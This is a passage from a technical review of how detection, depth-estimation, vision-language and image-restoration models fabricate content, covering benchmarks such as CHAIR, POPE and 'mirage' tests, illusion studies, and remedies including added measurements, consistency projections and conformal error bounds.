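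Too little use of context can also cause false detections. Pato and colleagues show a detector reporting a banana and an umbrella in a clock, and a sports ball in the leaves of a tree. They trained a second network to adjust the detector's scores using the list of detected labels, boxes and scores, but not the picture. It lowered the scores of duplicates and out-of-place objects, and raised average precision, a standard measure of accuracy out of 100, by 0.5 to 1 point. It could also lower the score of a real object in an unusual place, such as an elephant in a living room.

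### Erasing the object

A more direct test is to erase an object, fill the gap with plausible background, and run the model again. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes this test on photographs of harbour seals. When ice replaced a seal, a YOLOv9 detector stopped reporting it in nearly all cases, so the icy setting alone usually wasn't enough to produce a detection. Objects that resembled seals caused more errors, with the detector reporting 10 of 20 boats inserted in place of seals as seals.

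*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports a similar result for Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt describes. Given the prompt "object on the street", the detector reported almost nothing where the researchers had erased objects, but it reported 162 of the 179 plain grey ovals they had added. If a grey oval counts as a false object, the error came from its visible edges rather than the surrounding street.

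Vision-language models can do much worse. In *CFCamo*, Li, Yoshie and Ieiri (2026) tested Seg-R1-7B, a model trained to find camouflaged objects. They erased the object from every picture in three standard test sets and told the model it could answer "none". The model still drew a box in 38% of the edited pictures in the largest set.

This prior concerns the task more than the scene. Standard training pictures for camouflage always contain a target, so a model is never wrong to draw a box. The researchers checked this with another model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They first trained it briefly on equal numbers of pictures with and without a target. In the main round, they trained one version only on pictures with a target and the other on pairs of original and edited pictures. The ranges below cover the three test sets.

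| Model | Found the target when present | Failed to answer "none" when it was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Seg-R1-7B | 78–90% | 21–38% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before extra training | 68–88% | 3–11% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, main training with targets only | Nearly 100% | 95–99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, main training on pairs | 89–94% | 3–8% |

The two trained versions did about equally well on the standard tests, which contain no empty scenes and so can't reveal the problem. The same program erased the objects for both training and testing, so the paired version may have achieved its low error rate by recognising traces of the editing. A test on unedited photographs with no camouflaged object would help rule this out.

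Conventional detectors may have done better when objects were erased because of how they were trained. Most regions of an ordinary training photograph contain no seal, so a seal detector learns from many examples of background. Seg-R1 instead gives an answer for the whole picture, and its camouflage training included no pictures where the right answer was "none".

Li, Juvekar and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning*, replaced objects with similar ones instead of erasing them. In one of their 3,673 pairs of pictures, a yellow taxi takes the place of a blue bus. They asked models to mark the pixels of the missing object and scored the false mask:

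score = (α × area on the similar object + area elsewhere) / (α × area of the similar object)

The weight α is greater than 1, so marking the similar object counts more than marking the background. The score is 0 if the model marks nothing and 1 if it marks exactly the similar object. For queries that named an object, LISA-7B scored 0.73 when asked for the original object in the edited picture, but 0.31 when asked for the replacement in the original picture. Eight of the nine models tested showed the same pattern, as did all nine for queries that described an object indirectly.

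The researchers conclude that models rely on context instead of visual evidence. Context may be part of the explanation, since the original object belonged to the scene. But the edited object may also keep some of the original's shape, and marking a taxi as a bus confuses two similar things. The seal and street tests are better evidence about context because nothing similar replaced the erased objects.

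Another experiment shows why researchers need to check for leftover traces of an object. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) blanked out an object inside three models, after the image encoder had processed the picture. The models still named the object in 19 to 33% of cases, but their success score for drawing a box around it was 6 to 11%. These answers probably came largely from traces that the encoder had spread to neighbouring parts of the picture, rather than from guessing based on context, because the researchers had kept only objects that the models stopped naming when the objects were erased from the photograph itself. Blanking out a wider area reduced correct naming to 11 to 21%.

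### False obstacles on a flat road

Depth models estimate how far away each part of a scene is. A single photograph leaves this ambiguous, because

size in the picture = f × real size / distance

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, a box 1 metre high at 10 metres and a box 2 metres high at 20 metres are both 100 pixels tall. A flat road can also carry a painting that looks just like a hole from one position. A depth model has to choose between such possibilities using what it learned from other scenes.

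*The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) gives an example in which scene context prevented a fabrication rather than causing it. Depth Anything V2, a widely used depth model, correctly estimated that a road with a deceptive pattern on it was flat when the input was the full driving scene. When the input was only the area around the pattern, the model produced a large obstacle that didn't exist.

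The researchers collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and large advertisements that create an illusion of depth. They outlined each illusion by hand, leaving out any real people or objects on top of it. They then made four random crops of each photograph and paired each crop with the full view, which gave 1,872 pairs.

Their measures use the second difference, which compares three neighbouring depths:

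second difference = left − 2 × middle + right

An even slope such as 4, 5, 6 gives 0, while a bump such as 5, 4, 5 gives 2. The researchers rescale the depths inside the illusion to a common range and calculate the size of the second differences. For each pair, they add up the largest tenth of these values, giving f for the full view and c for the crop. The Deviation Composite Score (DCS) measures false curvature across all pairs:

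DCS = √(mean(f)² + mean(c)²) + mean of √(f² + c²)

If every pair had f = 30 and c = 40, the DCS would be 50 + 50 = 100. The Confusion Composite Score (CCS) measures disagreement between the two views. It uses the average second difference in each view, f′ and c′, leaving out the smallest tenth of the values:

CCS = (|mean(f′ − c′)| + mean of |f′ − c′|) / √2

Both scores can be computed without the true depth. But because of the rescaling, the DCS doesn't show how tall a false obstacle is. The CCS compares amounts of curvature, so it could be zero even if the model put a bump on the left in one view and on the right in the other.

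To check that the scores respond to the illusion, the researchers used an image editor to replace the paintings with plain surfaces. The DCS was 861 with the illusions and 54 without them, and the CCS was about five times as high with them. Adding random noise to the plain versions raised their DCS to at most 65. These results are encouraging, but the check used only four scenes and 16 crops.

All the models tested had high scores on the full benchmark. The table gives a selection, with the CCS multiplied by 10,000.

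| Model | DCS | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything, large | 495 | 6.0 |
| ZoeDepth | 589 | 15.1 |
| Depth Pro | 649 | 16.0 |
| MiDaS | 670 | 9.2 |
| Depth Anything V2, large | 995 | 14.7 |
| Marigold | 1,427 | 47.0 |
| DepthFM | 2,083 | 101.3 |

A higher DCS doesn't always mean a model is more easily fooled. Nguyen and colleagues found that the second version of Depth Anything produces sharper false structures than the first, which raises its DCS. A model can also get a low score by predicting a smooth patch at the wrong depth.

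For the Depth Anything models, false curvature was consistently stronger in the crops than in the full views. The road example therefore fits a wider pattern, at least for this family of models. Missing context may not explain all of the difference, because a crop also gives the model a closer view of the painting. Resizing the full-view depth map to match the crop may also smooth out some of the map's curvature.

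### What a second camera adds

Two cameras side by side can often resolve the ambiguity. The shift of a point between their pictures, called disparity, depends on its distance:

disparity = distance between the cameras × f / depth

With two cameras 0.1 metres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point on a road 10 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between the two images. The bottom of a real hole, 12.5 metres away, would shift by 8 pixels. A painted hole shifts by 10 pixels because the paint is on the road's surface.

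In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from almost 3,000 scenes and about 200,000 images. It includes paintings on walls and floors, printed pictures, videos on screens, holograms and mirrors. The real-world part, recorded with a stereo camera and a depth sensor, covers only the paintings, printed pictures and videos. The table shows errors on the test set. The researchers helped the single-image models by using the true depth to correct the overall scale and offset of their predictions.

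| Type of model | Average disparity error, pixels | Pixels wrong by more than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single image, corrected | 4.4–5.7 | 25–40% |
| Stereo matching | 1.6–2.4 | 3–7% |
| Large multi-view models | 6.2–6.7 | 37% |

The multi-view models, DUSt3R and VGGT, can compare several images but did no better than the single-image models. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards single-image cues, which would give the extra views too little weight to help.

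Stereo matching can also fail, because it needs to find the same point in both pictures, and through glass or in a mirror the two cameras may record different reflections or backgrounds. On another benchmark, the average error of the stereo methods was 2.8 to 3.5 pixels on ordinary surfaces and 9.2 to 10.5 on transparent ones. Depth Anything V2 had an error of 7.2 on the transparent ones, so a learned prior was more useful there. Yao and colleagues combined the two approaches, using a vision-language model to help judge which one to trust in each area. Their system had an average error of 2.4 pixels over all surfaces, compared with 3.8 for the best stereo method.

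### Teaching a depth model to ignore paintings

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to correct Depth Anything V2 without a second camera. They kept the original model fixed and added about 4 million adjustable numbers, roughly 1% of its size. The training had two aims:

1. Inside each illusion, reduce the second differences and match simple surfaces fitted to the depth just outside it.
2. Everywhere else, stay close to the original model's depth.

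They trained on 421 of the scenes, along with ordinary street photographs, and tested on the other 47. The DCS fell by 94%, from 995 to 59, and the CCS by 87%. These reductions are partly due to the training, which directly penalised the curvature that the DCS measures. On the benchmark from Yao and colleagues, a more independent test, the adjusted model's disparity error was 1.75 pixels, about as good as stereo matching, although the model too had its scale and offset corrected.

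The next table compares false curvature with general accuracy, measured by how often a model correctly identifies the nearer of two points in a picture. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Version | DCS | Correct about the nearer point |
|---|---|---|
| Without the first aim | 989 | 97.1% |
| Both aims | 59 | 96.1% |
| Without the second aim | 43 | 94.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the encoder | 28 | 58.5% |

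The version with the least false curvature had lost most of its ability to estimate depth. Training for both aims lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and hardly changed results on two standard depth datasets. The researchers haven't yet tested the model on real potholes, kerbs or speed bumps. A model that has learned to flatten patterns on roads might flatten these too, and so miss real hazards.

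### When context helps

Context helps when the surroundings would look different if the structure weren't there. Suppose a crop shows a pattern on a road that makes a real obstacle 20 times as likely as a flat painting. The full view also shows an unbroken kerb and lane lines, which are 100 times as likely if the road is flat. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of a flat road. In the keyboard example, the rest of the desk may look the same either way, so it can't show that this desk is an exception.

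Training affects how heavily a model relies on each kind of evidence. Depth Anything V2 has separate versions for indoor and outdoor scenes. About 80% of the illusion photographs show outdoor scenes, yet the outdoor versions produced more false curvature, with a DCS of 1,085 to 1,439, compared with 707 to 840 for the indoor versions. When the medium-sized outdoor version correctly ignored an illusion, it often relied on cues at the sides of the image, such as horizons and kerbs. In scenes or crops without those cues, the outdoor versions tended to produce noisy, incoherent depth.

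## Do vision-language models report what they see or what they expect?

A vision-language model combines a vision system with a language model that has learned from huge amounts of text how people describe the world. If its description of a desk mentions a keyboard, the keyboard may come from the picture, from that text, or from both. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, outline the usual design:

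1. A vision encoder turns each small patch of the picture into a list of numbers.
2. A learned projection converts these lists into image tokens, in the same format as the tokens that stand for words.
3. The language model receives the image tokens, followed by the question.
4. It produces the answer one token at a time, based on the image tokens, the question and the answer so far.

When a vision-language model generates the next word, its choice does not have to depend on the image tokens. The word "fork" is likely to follow "a plate of food with broccoli and a" whatever the picture shows.

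Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out how much training rewards a model for using the picture. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. They prove that

lowest loss without the picture − lowest loss with it = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the picture V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose the question is what lies in front of a monitor, and the answer is a keyboard nine times in ten and a notebook otherwise. A model that ignores the picture and gives "keyboard" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33, while one that reads the picture perfectly has a loss of 0. If the answer is a keyboard 99 times in 100, the loss from ignoring the picture is only 0.06. A model therefore gains less from using the picture when the question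 makes the answer more predictable.

### Counting objects that aren't there

CHAIR, an early measure of false objects in captions, comes from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018). It covers 80 kinds of object in the COCO photographs used in the detector tests. A program finds the object words in a caption and compares them with the objects that people labelled in the picture or mentioned in their own captions. It then calculates two rates:

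CHAIRi = false objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with a false object / all captions

One model described a woman talking on a phone "while sitting on a bench", but there was no bench. The caption mentions three objects and one is not in the image, so its CHAIRi is 1/3.

The models of the time named at least one object that wasn't in the picture in 7.4 to 17.7% of their captions. Furniture made up 20 to 50% of these false objects, and for almost every model the most common one was a dining table, often after the word "sitting". The models tended to add laptops to captions of pictures with cats, and chairs to captions of pictures with dogs. When the test pictures combined objects that had never appeared together in training, one model's rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

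*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Yifan Li and colleagues, introduced POPE, which tests models with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fork in the picture?" Half of the questions name an object that is there, so a model that always answers "yes" is right half the time. The researchers chose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from those that most often appear with the objects in the picture. Models generally made the most mistakes on this last group.

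Researchers still use CHAIR, but the descriptions they score with it have become longer. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) tests models on detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, whereas the captions in 2018 averaged about nine words. If each object mentioned has a 5% chance of not being in the image, a caption with two objects contains an error about 10% of the time, and a description with 15 objects about 54% of the time. So the share of captions with an error can rise even if models are no less accurate about each object.

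Ordinary photographs are also a poor test of whether a model reports what it sees or what it expects, because most of them match what it would expect. For example, a model that reports a keyboard on every desk will usually be right. Two better kinds of test are removing the picture and changing it so that the expected answer is wrong.

### Questions without a picture

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models with no image attached. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to birds and number plates. The models were versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude current in late 2025. On average, they answered without mentioning the missing image or expressing any doubt more than 60% of the time. The researchers call such an answer a mirage.

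Many of the answers were very specific. When the researchers asked what type of tissue was on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 said kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said heart muscle, each citing features as proof. Gemini 3 Pro read a missing number plate as BYR 3342.

The rate depends on how the question is asked. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised it to between 90 and 100% for most models. The same models reported the missing image more often in their public chat apps than through their programming interfaces, but adding a line that said there was one attachment removed most of that advantage. Many of the prompts stated or strongly implied that an image existed, so the test partly measures whether a model accepts a false premise. GPT-5 judged the responses only on whether they said the image was missing or showed uncertainty, so a bare answer with no visual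 description would also count as a mirage.

In another test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Diseases were much more common among the answers than normal results and refusals. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, so a failed upload could lead to an urgent warning about a healthy patient. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that diseases were so common because images tend to enter training collections when they show something noteworthy. The prompt may also have contributed, since it asked for a "final diagnosis".

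Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six standard benchmarks with the images removed. They report that the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. Each cell in the table shows accuracy without images, then with them, for three of the benchmarks. The no-image figures are calculated from the paper's counts of correct answers.

| Model | MicroVQA (microscopy) | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) |
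|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44%, 62% | 44%, 66% | 48%, 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45%, 64% | 49%, 66% | 50%, 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32%, 69% | 38%, 78% | 45%, 81% |

By these counts, Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy. The paper also states that every model got more of its accuracy from the text than from adding the images, but this isn't true of Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

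The share of accuracy that a model keeps without images also includes lucky guesses. MedXpertQA-MM has five options per question, so random answers would be right 20% of the time. GPT-5.1 beat that by 24 points without images and by 46 with them, so the text accounted for about half of its lead over chance. Guessing distorts the share more on yes-or-no questions, such as those in the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. A model with 80% accuracy on such questions would appear to keep 63% of it if it guessed at random without the images.

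To test how well a model could score using only text, the researchers trained a small language model that can't process images. It learned from 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays from the public part of the ReXVQA benchmark. On the benchmark's private test questions, it beat every leading vision-language model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described the missing X-rays convincingly. Unlike the model, the radiologists hadn't studied thousands of the benchmark's questions, so the comparison is weak evidence of medical skill. But the result does show that a model can reach the top score on this benchmark by learning patterns in the questions.

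A final experiment gave GPT-5.1 questions without their images, either as if nothing were missing or with a note that the image had been removed and an instruction to guess. Its accuracy was lower with the note on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of the 30 subjects and higher in 5.

Since the model and the questions stayed the same, the change in wording probably caused the drop. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in a more cautious mode when it is guessing, and otherwise uses subtler patterns in the questions. They tested only one model and didn't examine its internal activity. The result still matters for benchmark design, because some designers remove guessable questions by asking a model to guess, and this method will miss some of those questions.

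### Does a model ignore a picture it has?

Answering without an image shows that a model can guess, but not that it ignores the images it receives. A doctor who can guess a diagnosis from a patient's history may still examine the scan carefully. Asadi and colleagues accept this point and say they don't claim that models never use images.

Some of their own results support the objection. They made stricter versions of the three benchmarks by removing every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image. Any of these models would score zero on the remaining questions if it gave the same answers with the image as without it. GPT-5.1 scored 67% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, so the images must have changed many of its answers. On MicroVQA it scored only 15%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

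The procedure removed about three quarters of the questions, but the text didn't necessarily give away the answers to all of those. If three models picked at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions.

The image also matters more in some areas than in others. Ahmed and colleagues tested five commercial models in ten areas, including documents, pathology and video. Adding the image raised accuracy by 77 percentage points in one area and by 1 point in another.

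They also tested ten openly available models with the wrong picture instead of none. Each question came with a black image, an unrelated image, or a different image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. A response didn't count as a mirage if it pointed out the problem or described what an unrelated image showed. Even so, the mirage rates ranged from 45% to 88%. These models often answered as though they had been given a different picture, which is stronger evidence against them than answering with no picture.

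Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for the same behaviour when the correct image was present. They asked two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct, each question with and without its image. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the answer was the same both times and the wording was similar, and "non-mirage-like" if the model had said, without the image, that it couldn't answer.

They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the label from the model's internal activity:

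probability of mirage-like = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is a list of numbers recording the activity in one layer, w and b are learned weights, and σ turns the result into a probability. If a probe this simple can separate the two kinds of response, the activity differs between them in a consistent direction.

A probe might succeed just by detecting the topic. To make this harder, the researchers reworded each question four times and trained the probes on pairs of responses that had different labels but answered nearly the same question about the same image. They also trained a classifier on the text of the responses alone. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

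| Benchmark | Ovis, probe | Ovis, text only | Qwen, probe | Qwen, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 75% | 62% | 72% | 59% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65% | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| MedXpertQA | 68% | 67% | 57% | 45% |

The probes beat the text classifier every time, though sometimes only narrowly. Another type of probe, trained on the difference in activity with and without the image, reached 97% for Ovis and 96% for Qwen on VQA-RAD. Those scores may be partly a result of how the label is defined, since it depends on how similar the two responses are, and similar responses are likely to produce similar activity.

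A more serious weakness is that the labels can't distinguish using the image from guessing when both lead to the same answer. If an X-ray shows pneumonia and the model would have guessed pneumonia without it, the response counts as mirage-like even if the model used the X-ray. So the probes may partly detect cases where the image matches the guess.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text without using visual information. In the other, it forms a false internal picture and answers from that. They propose the second kind mainly because the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the question's text gives little help. They found signs of mirages only in the language model, not in the vision encoder or the projection. They call the two-part explanation a hypothesis and the evidence correlational, because they didn't test whether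 changing the model's internal activity changed its answers.

### Pictures that contradict expectation

A picture of a three-legged chicken gives a clearer test, because a model that relies on expectation rather than the picture will answer that it has two legs. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, edited pictures of familiar things in this way and asked neutral questions such as how many legs the animal has. The five models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all scored 100% on the unedited pictures.

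| Edited picture | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2% |
| Car and shoe logos, such as Adidas with four stripes | 6% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9% |
| Grids of shapes with one cell that breaks the pattern | 22% |
| Chessboards with a piece missing or replaced | 26% |

The models' average accuracy was 17% when a set of optical illusions was included, and 76% of their answers matched the familiar version. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%. Vo and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Grok-4 did similarly badly to the other models.

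A model that is bad at counting could also produce many of these answers. Most of the edits change the count by one, so a model that overlooks one of a dog's five legs will answer "four", which is also the expected number. The perfect scores on unedited pictures don't rule this out, because a model can give the right number of legs for a dog without counting them.

In their next, more informative experiment, the researchers removed the background from the edited pictures or changed it so that the subject looked less familiar. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, while the share of expected answers fell by 41 points. The models still counted badly, and about half of that fall came from their switching to a different wrong answer. This is good evidence that the familiar scene had been causing many of the errors.

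The grids show that a model's expectations can also come from the picture itself. The researchers had just invented the grids, so no model could have learned them from the internet. Yet 56% of the wrong answers were the number that would have fitted the pattern in the surrounding cells.

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested models on pictures that resemble ten famous illusions but contain no trick. In one, two lines with arrowheads look different in length because they are different. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro treated most of these pictures as illusions, for example by answering that the lines were really the same length. They did so for nearly all of the pictures when the question began "In the following visual illusion". The study used few pictures, but a failure to detect the differences is unlikely to explain the errors, since some of the differences were huge.

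The newest models tested this way do better in some respects. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew new versions of 25 illusions and showed them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without extended reasoning. When asked which of two things was really larger or lighter, the models gave the illusory answer in at most 13% of cases, and Sonnet in fewer than 1%. When there was a real difference of 10%, Haiku without reasoning identified it 77% of the time, and the other three set-ups did so at least 99% of the time. The results suggest an improvement, but they don't show how large it is, because both models come from one company and the pictures differ from Ullman's.

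The illusory answers returned when Watanabe asked how the pictures looked. To find out whether the picture caused them, he also drew reversed versions, in which the same illusion should make the other line look longer, and measured

D = answers naming the illusory side / all answers naming a side

A model that always answers "top" has a D of 0.5. With reasoning, Sonnet had an average D of 0.85, even after the prompt had stated the true answer. It scored 1.00 on the Müller-Lyer illusion, so its answers followed the direction of the arrowheads in each drawing. It could perceive the lines as unequal, or it could recognise the arrowheads and recall which line people say looks longer. Watanabe says his data can't separate these possibilities. Since the question was about appearance, an answer that correctly predicts what people see isn't a fabrication.

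The Kanizsa triangle, a three-disc version of the Kanizsa square, gave a different result. The models reported a triangle 90 to 100% of the time even in Watanabe's control pictures, where the cuts faced outwards and people see no triangle. When simply asked what it saw, Sonnet reported a triangle more often in the controls than in the illusion, by 37 to 45 percentage points. Recognising a famous figure explains this better than sensing illusory edges does, although some answers may refer to the triangular arrangement of the discs. On three other figures, the models likewise reported a spiral or movement in 94 to 100% of answers about controls that lacked the effect.

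### What causes the false descriptions?

Language priors are the most common explanation for invented objects. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this by training one model to predict objects from the picture alone and another to predict the next word from the earlier words alone. Captioning models that invented few objects tended to make the picture model's mistakes, and those that invented many tended to make the word model's. This is a correlation across a handful of models, so something else, such as the quality of their visual features, could explain both patterns.

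Experiments that change the text provide causal evidence that it affects what models report. When Vo and colleagues added the subject's name to an edited picture, such as "Adidas" above a logo with four stripes, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points. Rohrbach and colleagues prevented a captioning model from naming absent objects, and the words that came after the false object changed 47% of the time. Naming one absent object can therefore lead a model to name another, as when a caption mentioned a nonexistent cat and then a nonexistent chair.

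Weak visual features also matter, at least in older models. Rohrbach and colleagues removed parts of one captioning model and retrained it. Removing its attention mechanism, which focuses on different areas of the picture, raised the share of captions that named an object not in the picture from 10.8% to 14.2%. Also removing the features that record objects' locations raised it to 25.7%. This is causal evidence, but it comes from small networks trained in 2018.

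In newer models, the information often reaches the vision encoder. Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the encoders of vision-language models, and it identified the number of an animal's legs with 95% accuracy. They conclude that the language model may override what the encoder has recorded. The probe shows that the encoder contains this information, but not that the language model can use it. Vision-language models trained specifically to count scored 36% on the edited pictures, about twice the average of the five general models, so the ability to extract a count also seems to matter. But the counting models differ from the general ones in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't establish that counting training caused the higher score.

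Training that never rewards "not visible" can explain errors that better vision wouldn't fix. Ahmed and colleagues point out that standard training examples always pair a question with a suitable picture, so the loss is the same whatever a model would do with a missing or mismatched one. They suggest that the model fills the gap with the kind of picture that usually goes with the question:

p(answer | question, no picture) = average of p(answer | question, picture) over likely pictures

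In the keyboard example, such a model would answer "keyboard" about nine times in ten with no picture at all.

Two experiments give causal evidence that the training examples matter. In the camouflage tests described earlier, a model trained only on pictures with a target was almost unable to answer "none". Ahmed and colleagues added training examples where the right response was to decline, and mirages became much rarer in every model they tried. Neither experiment tests the averaging formula. A model might answer without filling in any particular picture, because it has never learned to decline.

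## What reduces fabrication, and at what cost?

A model that must give one realistic answer to an ambiguous measurement can't always avoid inventing detail, so the most direct remedy is to measure more. Other remedies correct the output, show how uncertain it is, or change the model's training.

### Measuring more

In the two-pixel example, repeating the average reading would reduce the noise but still not show which side is dark. That requires a measurement that gives different values for (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). MRI scanners can get such measurements from several receiver coils, each most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it. Suppose one coil records the left pixel at full strength and the right pixel at half strength, and another does the reverse. Their average readings are 0.30 and 0.45 for (0.2, 0.8), and 0.45 and 0.30 for (0.8, 0.2). Both coils record during the same scan, so the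 main cost is hardware. The software also needs an accurate estimate of each coil's sensitivity, which Çukur and colleagues describe as critical.

When the coils don't provide enough information, the scanner has to record more spatial frequencies. A scan accelerated eight times collects an eighth of the full data, so halving the acceleration doubles the data and roughly doubles the scan time. Longer scans mean fewer patients per day and give each patient more time to move, which also causes artifacts.

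Collecting more data can greatly reduce fabrication. In the MRI tests described earlier, sFRC flagged more than a fifth of patches in both network and total variation reconstructions from a third of the data, but only 1% when the data were nearly complete.

The choice of measurements matters as well as their number. Skipping lines at regular intervals produces displaced copies of real structures, while skipping them at random produces interference that looks more like noise. Çukur and colleagues note that random skipping helps methods based on sparsity. It might also make a network less likely to sharpen a displaced copy of a groove into a false groove, but that would need testing. Some systems set the number of measurements according to how much uncertainty remains. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) describes imaging methods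 that collect more measurements to narrow the range of possible answers for a particular task.

### Making the output match the measurement

A consistency projection corrects an output that contradicts the measurement. If x̂ is the model's output, y the measurement and A the forward model, then

corrected output = x̂ − A⁺(Ax̂ − y)

The term in brackets is the mismatch, and the pseudoinverse A⁺ turns it into the smallest change to the image that removes it. The same formula can be written as

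corrected output = A⁺y + (x̂ − A⁺Ax̂)

The first term is the measured part, which now comes entirely from the data. The second is the null-space part of the model's output, which the projection leaves unchanged. The instrument can't record this part, because A(x̂ − A⁺Ax̂) = Ax̂ − Ax̂ = 0.

Suppose the true image is (0.8, 0.2), the reading is 0.5, and the model outputs (0.1, 0.7). The output's average is 0.4, so the projection adds 0.1 to both pixels and returns (0.2, 0.8). The average now matches the reading, but the edge is still reversed, and the total squared error falls only from 0.74 to 0.72.

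The projection is more useful when a false detail would strongly affect the data if it were real, as the added mass would have in Iagaru and colleagues' brain scans.

An exact projection also reproduces the noise in the measurement. If a blur reduces a fine pattern to 1% of its strength, A⁺ multiplies that pattern by 100 to restore it, so noise of 0.01 becomes a false pattern of strength 1. Many methods therefore move only part of the way at each step:

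x ← x − αAᴴ(Ax − y)

Here α is the step size and Aᴴ is the conjugate transpose of A. These smaller steps let developers balance the data against a prior, but they don't change the null-space part either. Both versions also depend on a correct forward model, and if A is wrong, they force the image to agree with the wrong physics.

### Showing where the output may be wrong

A system can also leave its output unchanged and show the user which parts are uncertain. Several samples can show this if they vary enough, but *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation* points out that their variation reflects only the uncertainty from limited measurements, not the possibility that the prior is wrong for the new images.

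Conformal methods use cases with known answers to set a limit on the error. A simple version has four steps:

1. Restore 99 images whose true versions are known.
2. Calculate the error of each restoration and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th error as the limit.
4. For each new image, state that the error is no larger than this limit.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The statement is therefore true at least 90% of the time however good or bad the model is, but a bad model gets a high limit.

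The same idea can produce a map of which parts of a picture a user can trust. *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformalized Generative Models* (2025) starts with any estimate of how uncertain each pixel is, such as the variation between samples. Calibration then sets the cut-off for the trusted area, called a "confidence mask". If the estimate misses many false details, the cut-off has to be stricter, and the trusted area shrinks.

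*Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) describes a mask that covers areas surgeons shouldn't trust in enlarged video from cameras inside the body. To place the mask, a small network predicts the error at each pixel from the restoration model's internal activity, and it runs fast enough for live video.

These guarantees apply to the average case. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that they may not hold for a subgroup. Suppose 5% of patients have a rare disease. A method could be wrong for all of them and still be right for 90% of patients overall, if it were right for 94.7% of the others.

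They can also fail when the data change. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee held on familiar images but not on images from a different source, or when the mix of diagnoses changed. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), sets of answers meant to contain the right one for 90% of patients did so for 97% in the original data but only 22 to 25% in a different patient population. One model gave a single answer for every new patient, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

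That study predicted kidney disease risk and didn't restore images, so its figures don't show how far coverage would fall for a restored scan. *Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) calculates limits on the quality of accelerated MRI scans. The researchers say their methods need more work to withstand distribution shift and aren't ready for practical use.

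A hospital could recalibrate the method on its own patients, but it would need their true images. *Self-supervised Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Problems* (2025) avoids that need by estimating the error from the measurements alone. It requires a forward model of full rank, because otherwise the range of possible images can be unbounded. It therefore can't be used for the two-pixel instrument, where the unknown is the part of the image in the null space.

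A guarantee about a mask also does not show whether a doctor will act on it. The earlier experiment with partly covered lines suggests that a visible mark can reduce trust, but judging the tilt of a line is very different from reading a scan under time pressure.

### Training against a hallucination score

If a program can measure false detail, developers can train a restoration model to produce less of it. The researchers behind *Hallucination Score* couldn't easily use GPT-4o's ratings for this, because they are expensive and don't show how a small change to a pixel would affect them. They instead rewarded a model when DINO, an image-recognition network, produced similar features for its output and the original photograph:

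reward = feature similarity + λ × quality term

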